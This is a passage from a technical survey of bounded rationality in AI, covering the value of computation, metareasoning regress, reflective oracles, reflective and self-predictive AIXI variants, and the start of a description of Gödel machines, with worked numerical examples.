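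A designer who cares about a rare environment can give it more weight in training. Li and Teng show that if no environment's weight at test time is more than $C$ times its weight in training, the error is at most of order $\log C+C\eta$. For $\eta=0.001$ and $C=1{,}000$, that is about 11, up to a constant factor. They see this as a reason to generate extra training data for important but uncommon tasks. But the designer then has to know which tasks are important, and the universal prior was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

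## Programs that reason about their own reasoning

An agent that learns still has to divide its time among possible computations. A chess program can analyse one line of play further, switch to another, or stop and move. It might follow its designer's fixed schedule or use metareasoning to choose its next computation. The definition of bounded optimality allows either. Whether the best program uses metareasoning depends on how much metareasoning improves its actions and how much time it takes.

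### The value of a computation

A computation is useful in the same way as a piece of information, because it can lead to a better choice. In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how to put a value on information, and Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, credit James Matheson and I. J. Good with independently extending the idea to computation two years later. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the version in a 1991 book by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a computation $S$ is

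$$V(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[U(\alpha_S)-U(\alpha)\big]-TC(|S|).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the action that looks best now, $\alpha_S$ is the action that will look best after the computation, and $TC(|S|)$ is the utility lost to the time the computation takes. The value is therefore the expected gain from a better choice minus the loss from delay.

Suppose a chess program's best move gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning, and another move gives it 50 per cent. Ten more seconds of analysis would raise the estimate for the other move to 80 per cent with probability 1/4, and lower it to 40 per cent otherwise. The program would switch moves only in the first case, so the expected gain is $\tfrac14\times0.2=0.05$. If using ten seconds lowers the chance of winning by 0.02, the analysis has a net gain of 0.03. If it lowers the chance by 0.06, the program should move at once. Analysis that could only shift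 the estimate for the other move to 45 or 55 per cent would bring no gain, because the program would make the same move either way.

An ideal program would keep running the computation with the highest value until no computation had a positive value, and then act. But the formula is exact only if the program acts as soon as $S$ is finished. If the program can keep computing, the value of $S$ also depends on every computation it would run afterwards, so it would have to plan all of them to calculate that value exactly.

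### Looking one step ahead

Russell and Wefald's shortcut was to value each step of reasoning as if it were the last. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) applied this single-step assumption to the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them. They also showed that the assumption is "untenable in general".

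An example from Hay and colleagues shows the error. An agent must choose between two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds. Option 1 succeeds half the time. Option 2 has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, with equal probability, and the agent can simulate it to find out which. Each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the agent's total reward.

Both options are worth 0.5 at the start. If the first simulation succeeds, option 2 is worth about 0.556. A second success would only confirm the choice, and a failure would make the options equal again, so one more simulation can't improve the expected result. The short-sighted rule stops there because it accounts for only one further simulation, although two failures in a row after the first success would make option 1 the better choice. Its average score is about 0.523 after subtracting the penalty for simulating. The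 best rule continues until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average, and its average score is 0.532.

### Choosing computations optimally

Hay and colleagues treat the selection of computations as a decision problem. The state consists of the results so far, and the agent can either run another computation, which lowers utility by $c$, or stop and take the option that looks best. They prove that whenever the short-sighted rule continues, the optimal rule does too, so the short-sighted rule may stop too early but never too late. They also prove that if the short-sighted rule would stop now and in every state the agent could reach from here, then stopping now is optimal.

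They also prove a limit on the expected number of computations $N$ under the optimal rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\le\frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big]-\max_i\mu_i\Big),$$

where $U_i$ is the true value of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ is its current estimate. The bracket is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent would gain on average if it learned every $U_i$ for free. In the example this is about 0.083, so the optimal rule runs at most 17 simulations on average.

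The agent can spend more than 0.083 on a single decision. After equal numbers of successes and failures it is back where it started, and since it can't recover what it has already spent, it should continue just as it did at the beginning. Two simulations bring it back to this point with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but the probability of one success and one failure is $2\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac23$.) About one time in 1,500 the agent is still undecided after 18 simulations, when it has spent 0.09. There is no limit to how many simulations it can run, although the optimal rule stops eventually with probability 1.

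In other cases the number of simulations has a firm limit. If option 2's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the optimal rule never runs more than $1/(4c)-3$ simulations, which is 47 for a cost of $c = 0.005$ per simulation. Each new result then moves the estimate less than the last, so eventually the expected benefit of simulating further is less than its cost.

Hay and colleagues show that an agent can't always choose the best computation by giving every option its own score and simulating whichever has the highest. This method is optimal for certain "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which every trial has a real payoff. It fails for computations because the best option to simulate first can depend on the value of another option that the agent has no need to simulate. In their example, option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth either 0.25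 or 1.75, and a third option has a known value. Simulating option 1 or 2 reveals its exact value but subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If the known value is 0, the agent should simulate option 1 first, for an expected total of 1.05 compared with 1.01. If the known value is 1, it should simulate option 2 first, for 1.20 compared with 1.14.

Go programs of the time nevertheless used bandit methods to choose which games to simulate. These methods avoid moves that look bad, as a gambler would avoid a slot machine that rarely pays, even though simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. They also have no rule for when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues modified a strong Go program, Pachi, to choose its simulations at the current position by their estimated value, stop when that value became very small, and save the unused simulations for later moves. On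 a small board, with 10,000 simulated games per move, the modified version won 64 per cent of its games against the bandit version. Its advantage was smaller with far fewer simulations, because stopping early then led to poor moves, and also with far more, because the saved simulations then helped little.

They also proposed a compromise, the "blinkered" rule, which looks any number of steps ahead but considers computations about only one option at a time. It clearly beat the short-sighted rule and a bandit method in simulated choices among 25 options. Callaway and colleagues later found in *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) that a learned rule did no better than the blinkered one on simple decisions. On planning problems, where the blinkered rule doesn't directly apply, the learned rule beat both the short-sighted rule and a generalised blinkered rule.

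### The regress

Finding the optimal rule for the problem with the 47-simulation limit takes time proportional to $1/c^2$, or about 40,000 steps up to a constant factor. Hay and colleagues recommend finding it when the decision is critical or the simulations are slow, and some simulations take hours. For a fast simulation, working out whether to run it can easily take longer than running it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that optimal metareasoning is intractable in general, but that a limited amount can still do better than either no metareasoning or an attempt at the optimal kind.

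The agent therefore needs to decide how much effort to put into choosing its computations. That decision also takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to put into it. If an agent chooses actions imperfectly because thinking takes effort, we have no obvious reason to assume that it chooses its way of thinking perfectly. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in 1967, when he asked whether decision theory could allow for the effort of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

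Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, formalizes the regress. In his example, an agent can take \$100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and \$200 if it isn't. The agent knows the number and the rule but not whether the number is prime, so Lipman treats this as uncertain, even though one of the two possibilities is logically impossible.

1. At the lowest level the agent has two options, the \$100 and the prize.
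2. It can also try to resolve its uncertainty before choosing, for example by testing the number on a calculator. Every such procedure is a further option.
3. The agent may not know how long a test takes or whether the calculator can handle it. This is new uncertainty, and the agent may have ways to reduce that too, such as buying a book of algorithms.
4. Each further level adds procedures for resolving the uncertainty about the level below.

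Lipman looks for a point where this regress stops, with the model including every procedure the agent could use to resolve its uncertainty and all its uncertainty about those procedures. If $D(S)$ is the set of procedures available to an agent with uncertainty $S$, he needs a set $D$ such that $D=D(S)$ when $S$ covers all the uncertainty about $D$.

Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are generally not enough. A procedure might investigate something from level 1, then something from level 2, and continue upwards without end. It belongs to no finite level, but it becomes an option once all the finite levels are in place, and the agent may be uncertain about it. Lipman therefore adds levels beyond the finite ones, numbering them with infinite ordinals. He proves that there are eventually so many levels that no procedure can draw on levels all the way to the top, so the next level adds nothing new.

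The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can use, though the limit may be infinite. Without this limit, there would be at least as many computations as there are sets of possible states. A set always has more subsets than members, so the states could never cover the uncertainty about all the computations. For a real computer with a deadline, the finite levels are enough if every computation has finitely many possible results and uses finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and the number of steps has a limit.

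The modeller builds these levels to describe the agent's options. The agent doesn't have to reason through them and simply takes whichever option it believes is best. Lipman concludes that it is consistent to assume that an agent with limited rationality uses an optimal procedure for making decisions. But "optimal" here means best in the agent's own opinion, so an agent that guesses because it wrongly believes its calculator is useless is also optimal. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the final set of options or where the agent's opinions come from, and at the point where the regress stops, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

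### Judging the program from outside

Bounded optimality avoids the regress without any of this machinery. Whether a program chooses its computations by a crude rule, a careful calculation or ten levels of metareasoning, it produces certain actions at certain times, and its score reflects any delays. We can compare programs' scores without asking whether each program was right to think as it did. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalls that he wanted a definition of intelligence that would "necessarily have a solution".

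Russell and Subramanian compare the change to one in moral philosophy, from judging individual acts to judging general rules for acting. The philosophical article *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses a similar response to the regress, "the way of indirection", in which behaviour is rational if it results from rational deliberation. This response requires a standard for rational deliberation. In bounded optimality, the standard is the program's expected utility, but this depends on the designer's environments and probabilities.

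The regress doesn't disappear for the designer, who still has to decide how long to search for a better program.

Reflection is also optional under the original definition, because a program's score depends only on its actions and their timing. A program that reasons about its computations scores the same as one whose designer wrote down the resulting choices in advance. The mail sorter works in the second way, running its networks in a fixed order without considering whether to run another. It doesn't need to consider this, because the only useful thing it learns while it waits is that the deadline hasn't come yet, and the designer can allow for that beforehand.

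### Reading the deadline

Reflection can help when the program learns something about its time limit that the designer didn't know. Programs A, B and C from the earlier example need 1, 10 and 100 steps per action and score 0.6875, 0.775 and 0.831 if they finish in time. If the deadline is 12 steps in half of all runs and 120 in the other half, B always finishes and scores 0.775, while C finishes only half the time and averages 0.416.

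Program D spends one step reading the deadline, then runs B if the deadline is under 100 steps and C otherwise. It finishes in time in both cases, after 11 or 101 steps, and averages 0.803. D's only representation of itself is how long B and C take, which it uses to choose between them.

The advantage depends on how quickly D can read the deadline. If reading took three steps, B would finish at step 13, too late for the short deadline. D could run A instead, but would then average only 0.759, less than B scores without reading the deadline.

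A program can also skip the reading and run B and then C, provided the machine keeps the best finished answer and uses it at the deadline, as the mail sorter does. B finishes at step 10 and C at step 110, so this program also averages 0.803. The table shows how small changes to the deadlines affect the comparison.

| Program | 12 or 120 steps | 12 or 105 steps | Always 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
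| B | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| C | 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.831 |
| B, then C | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| D | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0 |
| D, allowing for its own step | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.775 |

With a long deadline of 105 steps, D is better than the fixed sequence, because a program has time for C only if it skips B. If the deadline is always exactly 100 steps, D scores nothing. It starts C because C takes 100 steps, but it has already used one step for reading, so C finishes at step 101. If even 3.5 per cent of runs have a deadline of exactly 100 steps and the rest have 12 or 120 as before, D no longer does better than B.

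D can avoid this mistake by including the reading step in its calculation. It then runs B and scores 0.775, but C scores 0.831 by starting at once. When the deadline never varies, D gains nothing from reading it and uses up the step that C needs. Reflection is therefore worthwhile only in some environments and with some computation budgets.

### Reflection under the universal prior

Under the combined standard, every program has the same deadline of $t$ steps per action in every environment. The designer knows $t$, so a program doesn't need to read it. The great variety of environments under the universal prior is therefore no reason to favour programs that reflect on their deadline.

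The usefulness of further thinking does vary. In the simplest of the three environments in the earlier example, A earns 1 and C earns 0.95, while C does at least as well as the other two programs everywhere else. If recognising the environment took no computation, a program that ran A in the simplest one and C in the others would score 0.856, which is 0.025 more than C alone. The computation needed to recognise the environment would reduce that gain.

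Orseau and Ring's embedded measure is more favourable to reflection, because the environment also determines how much computation the agent gets. Under the universal prior, that amount could follow any computable pattern. A program of $l$ bits can't list the right response to every pattern, but it can include a short general rule, such as continuing to compute while the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. This is a reasonable argument for reflection, though not a proof. The rule still needs estimates of the gain, and the code and time for making them count against the same limits.

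The mail sorter simulations offer some indirect support. The sequence of networks had an advantage when letters arrived irregularly, and Russell and Subramanian infer from this that a bounded agent should probably have "a variety of default behaviours of graded sophistication". But the sorter benefited from having several networks without any metareasoning, so the result is better evidence for variety within a program than for reflection.

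No theorem can show that reflection is necessary under every version of the universal prior, because Leike and Hutter's result about universal machines also applies to programs that don't reflect. A designer could also choose a machine that gives 99 per cent of the weight to an environment with a deadline of exactly 100 steps, where C does better than D. For a simple, familiar machine, one could test the question by sampling environments with varying time limits, much as Legg and Veness sampled theirs, and comparing the same agent with and without a rule for choosing its computations.

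## Agents that predict themselves

Program D in the previous section represented itself by two numbers, the running times of B and C. An agent often needs to know more about itself than this, because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. It may also need to predict opponents who are trying to predict it. Simulating an opponent doesn't work in general, because if each player's program simulates the other's, neither simulation finishes.

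### The grain of truth problem

AIXI learns to predict its environment because its prior gives that environment some weight. The prior may give no weight to an environment that contains another AIXI, since AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. Widening the class of environments doesn't solve this. If we add every environment that a program with a halting oracle can generate, the best agent for the wider class is again harder to compute than the environments in it.

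Game theorists faced the same difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, learn about each other by Bayesian updating and always choose a best response to their current beliefs. They proved that the players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth" about the strategies the others use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which all the players can meet this condition at once.

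Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state two requirements, which must hold for each player whatever strategies from the class the others use:

1. The player's beliefs give a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability in the actual game.
2. Some best response to those beliefs is itself in the class.

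The second requirement is easy to violate. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a class of strategies that each cooperate until a fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A player who is almost sure that the opponent will start defecting at step 50 should start at step 49, and that strategy is also in the class. The class therefore contains a best response to any beliefs about which of its strategies the opponent is using. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, some best responses are no longer in the class. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for any prior to give each strategy a positive probability.

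### An oracle that may randomise

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Consider programs that can flip coins and query an oracle $O$, and that respond to an input $x$ by printing 0 or 1 or by running forever. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the probability that program $T$ prints 1. A query consists of $T$, $x$ and a fraction $p$, and it asks whether this probability is above $p$. In the definition that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle is reflective if, for every query,

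$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers yes},\qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers no}.$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random. The definition is circular, because the program's behaviour can depend on the oracle's answers, but it still has solutions.

Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any $p$ below 0.3 and no for any $p$ above 0.5. Between those values, it may give either answer or randomise. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the oracle has a single threshold $q$ in this range and randomises only when $p$ is exactly $q$. A program can then find $q$ by repeatedly halving the range, and ten queries locate it to within a thousandth. If we treat $q$ as the probability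 of a 1 and $1-q$ as the probability of a 0, the oracle has in effect divided the 0.2 probability of running forever between the two outputs.

Suppose a program has a copy of its own code. It queries the oracle about whether it prints 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes.

- If $r$ is below one half, the program prints 1 with a probability above one half. The oracle must then always answer yes, so $r$ would have to be 1.
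- If $r$ is above one half, the program prints 0 with a probability above one half. The oracle must then always answer no, so $r$ would have to be 0.
- If $r$ is exactly one half, the program prints each symbol half the time. Neither condition applies, so the oracle is allowed to randomise.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle has to answer this query at random with even odds. If the program asks about a probability of 0.7 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 30 per cent of the time. Asking more often doesn't help. A program that makes 1,001 queries and does the opposite of the majority still gets a majority of yeses half the time. (A logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents on a similar statement, but the oracle's answers are consistent from the start.)

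The contradiction would return if a program could calculate $r$, because it could then do the opposite of the more likely answer without randomness. Leike and colleagues use this to prove that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. They first show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program that could solve the halting problem could calculate that oracle's answer probabilities, including $r$.

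The construction of the limit-computable oracle works in stages. At stage $k$, a search builds a table of probabilities for the answers to the first $k$ queries on a list, in multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checks that no answer has broken the rules so far. Then it looks for a finer table that covers one more query, and backtracks if there is none. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search backtracks to it only finitely often, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle. But nothing shows which revision is the last. The number of tables also grows quickly, to about $10^{30}$ for ten queries, although the search need not visit them all.

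### Reflective Solomonoff induction

Also in 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define new versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The hypotheses are all the programs that can query a given reflective oracle. The oracle fills in any missing probability, and simpler hypotheses can again have more weight. A suitable mixture of these hypotheses dominates them all and is itself in the class. Programs in the class can compute the mixture's forecasts to any accuracy, which ordinary programs can't do for Solomonoff's prior.

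This changes the argument that every computable predictor can be defeated. A program can still query which bit the reflective predictor gives the higher probability and write the other one. But the program is now one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor has to learn to match it. It can do so only by giving each bit a probability of exactly one half. The oracle then answers at random, so the program's bits are unpredictable.

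*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that the reflective predictor can also learn rules that cover only part of the data. For example, every even bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's prior can fail to learn the rule for the even bits if someone chooses the odd bits adversarially. This is also why joint AIXI could fail to learn that its reward always equalled its action.

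Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits and follows the rule for the even ones. The hypothesis is in the class because a program can compute those forecasts. Both have the same log loss on the odd bits, and the hypothesis has zero loss on the even bits. By dominance, the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most the rule's length in bits plus a constant. If this bound is 50 bits, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 50 times, however the odd bits are generated.

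The rule can also be a limit on probabilities, for example that after two 1s in a row, the probability of another 1 is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the rule and the constant again come to 50 bits, Kusum's bound implies that over an infinite sequence, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,700. The source must obey the rule but can otherwise be anything. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the rescaled version of Solomonoff's prior can learn probabilistic rules that cover only some of the bits. Kusum answers this question for the reflective predictor but not for the rescaled prior.

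The reflective predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. If it makes enough forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, the long-run share of 1s after those forecasts lies in that range. The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range, and "enough" means that the total weight grows without limit. If only half of those bits were 1s, a hypothesis that lowered these forecasts slightly would outperform the predictor by a margin that grows without limit, which dominance rules out.

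Kusum also asks whether the predictor's forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct all its hypotheses without further use of the oracle. They do for one specially built predictor, which stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts for histories of some 1s followed by a single 0. After such a history, a forecast of $\tfrac13+\tfrac13p$ encodes the probability $p$. This changes at most one forecast in any sequence, so the predictor still dominates the class. But reading the stored probabilities requires looking up forecasts for histories that may never occur.

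### Reflective AIXI

An agent also has to compare the values of its actions, and ties between them are one reason why AIXI is so hard to compute. A reflective oracle can settle the choice with one query. If the values of left and right are $V_L$ and $V_R$, on a scale from 0 to 1, take a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(V_L-V_R+1),$$

and ask whether this is above one half. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is 0.6, the oracle answers yes and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then equally good.

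Leike and colleagues use this method to prove that every environment in the reflective class has an optimal policy that a program can compute with the oracle. The 2015 paper stated this without proof. Because the mixture is also in the class, the class includes a computable environment that contains a reflective AIXI, and the agent's prior gives that environment positive weight.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated model of an embedded agent. If the oracle is limit computable, a randomised anytime algorithm can approximate the agent. No one has shown this for AIXI itself without allowing a margin of error.

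Many different oracles are reflective, because the definition doesn't say how to divide the probability that a program runs forever. Wyeth and colleagues point out that some reflective oracle makes any given probability distribution computable. A designer therefore has to choose an oracle as well as a universal machine, and in the results on games, all the players have to use the same oracle.

### What players can learn about each other

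The results depend on what the players know at the start.

| Known at the start | How the players choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and everyone's strategy | best response | an exact equilibrium exists, and programs with the oracle can play it |
| The game only, repeated forever with all moves visible | best response to beliefs | play comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium |
| Neither | best response to beliefs | play can stay out of equilibrium forever |
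| Neither | Thompson sampling | each player is almost certainly close to a best response in the long run |

The second result is that play converges to an approximate equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem for players with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues claimed this result in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, say that it was neither stated nor proved fully correctly there. In their version, each player models an opponent as a mixture over all strategies that a program with the oracle can play. For any margin $\varepsilon$, with probability 1 there is a time after which play closely resembles an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy.

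In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with even odds. But if the first player thinks the second will show heads 51 per cent of the time, the first should show heads every time, which makes the first player easy to exploit. A player has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly the same value, and in that case the oracle chooses. If the players care mostly about the next round, they end up close to the equilibrium of even odds.

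Earlier impossibility results had suggested that no interesting class of strategies could have a grain of truth. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if the payoffs include a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomise and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, because the players consider only countably many possibilities. The oracle can also fill in missing probabilities so that two values are exactly equal. This reply is valid but depends on much more precision than real players have.

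John Nachbar's impossibility results assume, among other things, that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that always picks an action the randomising one takes with at least some minimum probability. The reflective class contains no such deterministic strategy for some randomising strategies. At each step $t$, a program can use the oracle to find what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so at some step it must pick an action that this program never takes at that step.

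Players who don't know the game can do much worse. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two rounds out of three. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither ever tries, because both have dogmatic priors of the kind described earlier and expect no further reward if they deviate. This happens even though both priors give positive weight to the truth.

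Thompson sampling solves this by adding exploration. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment, and then picks again. It has to follow each policy long enough for a plan to work. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, it needs 459 steps to cover 99 per cent of the remaining weight. The required share rises towards 100 per cent over time.

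Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in a computable game do this, then for any $\varepsilon$ the probability that each is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. The agents don't need to know the rules, or even that other agents exist, and their strategies are limit computable. They may still respond badly in situations that never come up. As with other asymptotic results, an agent that has fallen into a trap also counts as playing a best response from then on.

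### Self-AIXI

An agent that works out a plan from scratch at every step repeats a great deal of computation. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, propose an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead. Self-AIXI has two mixtures, $\xi$ over environments and $\zeta$ over policies, and it updates the second by observing what it does. After a history $h$, it chooses

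$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, whereas Self-AIXI optimises only the current one. If this action is better than the one $\zeta$ predicted, the self-model learns from the improvement, and later choices can build on it.

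Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves their own search finds. Catt and colleagues also compared simple approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

Their main theorem is that the difference between Self-AIXI's expected reward and AIXI's tends to zero on average, over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. One of the proof's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class that its self-model considers, which is another grain-of-truth condition. Catt and colleagues don't construct an interesting class with this property, but Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

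The other assumption is that the policy is "sensible off-policy". An agent's shortfall is the difference between the best possible value and the value of its own behaviour. The assumption requires the average shortfall after the worst possible next action to be less than $1/\gamma$ times the average shortfall after the agent's usual action, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore allows an increase of only about 1 per cent. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues call it slightly unnatural and say that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

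The earlier example, in which going up always gives 0.5 and 29 unrewarded steps down in a row unlock a reward of 1 forever, shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Suppose the agent knows these rules. A plan to go down 29 times is worth about 0.75, so AIXI follows it. But if Self-AIXI's self-model predicts that the agent would go straight back up after any step down, Self-AIXI values a step down at $0.99\times0.5=0.495$, which is less than 0.5. It therefore goes up every time and never tests the prediction. Its shortfall would grow by 3 per cent after one step down, from about 0.247 to about 0.255, so the assumption rules this case out. A universal self-model alone does not rule it out, because we can give the self-model a dogmatic belief about the agent's own behaviour, much as Leike and Hutter did for environments.

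Wyeth and colleagues also correct the definition of Self-AIXI. One of the original formulas doesn't update the self-model on the action being considered, an omission they think was unintended. They show that a consistent Self-AIXI exists, but they don't prove that it converges to AIXI.

### Predicting oneself and others together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them in a single prior over "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's actions can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

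This matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability $q$, it expects $3q$ from cooperating and $5-4q$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. It recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

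The paper defines new kinds of equilibrium for agents that reason evidentially. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. In an embedded equilibrium, the beliefs about similarity reflect the agents' actual similarities. The main convergence theorem is that agents whose priors contain a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. A universal prior built with reflective oracles meets this condition.

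The paper also proves that such a prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. If a universe's description specifies the other agent separately, the probability that both have the same program is about $2^{-1000}$. But describing a universe that runs one program twice might take only ten extra bits, which would make the probability of a copy about one in a thousand. The agent would still need a lot of evidence before the copy hypothesis alone could raise $q$ above 71 per cent, so the prior allows cooperation based on similarity but doesn't guarantee it.

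### Self-prediction with limited computation

None of these agents is feasible. Even with a limit-computable oracle, an agent with a deadline may have to act on an answer that the search will later revise. The theorems about games include no estimate of how long learning takes. They also assume that all players use the same finished oracle, but two agents that stopped the search for an oracle at different points could have different answers to the same query. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for separate players, but think it makes more sense for one agent that models both itself and its environment, or perhaps for members of the same culture.

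They nevertheless see a possible connection with real agents. People and computers have limited resources, so when they reason about each other's reasoning, they have to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how the regress might end. Leike and colleagues similarly hope that limit computability will lead to practical methods. These are reasonable motives for studying the ideal case, but no theorem here shows that an agent with more resources does better than one with fewer, or how much of its resources an agent should use to predict itself.

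Self-AIXI offers a more concrete way to save computation. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, a plan that looks 20 steps ahead covers $4^{20}$ histories, about a trillion. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of searching for the best ones, so it can estimate the value of each action by averaging over random samples. Simulating 1,000 futures for each of the two actions takes 40,000 steps and gives estimates with a typical error of at most about 0.016, on a scale from 0 to 1. This saves computation only if the agent has a fast model of itself and its environment, since the universal mixtures are incomputable. Results from the five test environments suggest that a simple model can be good enough, though they are evidence for self-prediction and not for reflective oracles.

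A bounded agent can also plan more accurately by predicting its own actions than by assuming they will be ideal. Suppose a chess program can enter either a complicated position, which it would win 70 per cent of the time with perfect play, or a simple one, which it would win 55 per cent of the time. Because it will be short of time, it would win only 40 per cent of the complicated games but still 55 per cent of the simple ones. A planner that assumes perfect play chooses the complicated position, but a program that correctly predicts its own mistakes chooses the simple one and wins more often. Self-prediction helps here because the program will never play like AIXI, whereas Catt and colleagues want self-prediction to converge to AIXI's behaviour.

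Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computation as the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say that it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Faster code may greatly benefit a bounded agent but is of no use to one with unlimited computation.

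## Agents that rewrite their own code

A bounded agent may gain more from faster code than from any single good decision, but it has to judge a rewrite before it sees how the new code performs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposes that an agent should rewrite itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. His Gödel machine can replace any of its software in this way, including the part that searches for proofs. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who proved his incompleteness theorem with a sentence about its own provability.

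### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine has one life of $T$ time steps and starts with two programs that share its hardware. One is a problem solver, which interacts with the environment and may be any program, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which works from several kinds of axioms.

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms give the value of each input and the cost of each computation and action. One of them might add 3 to the total reward whenever a particular input equals 11.
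- Environment axioms contain the designer's assumptions about how the environment responds.
- Initial-state axioms describe the memory at step 1, including the whole initial program. This isn't circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the program's full text.
- Utility axioms define the goal, usually the expected total reward from the present step to step $T$.
- The rest are standard axioms of arithmetic and probability.

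From these axioms, the searcher can prove statements about what its own code will do and how much reward will follow.

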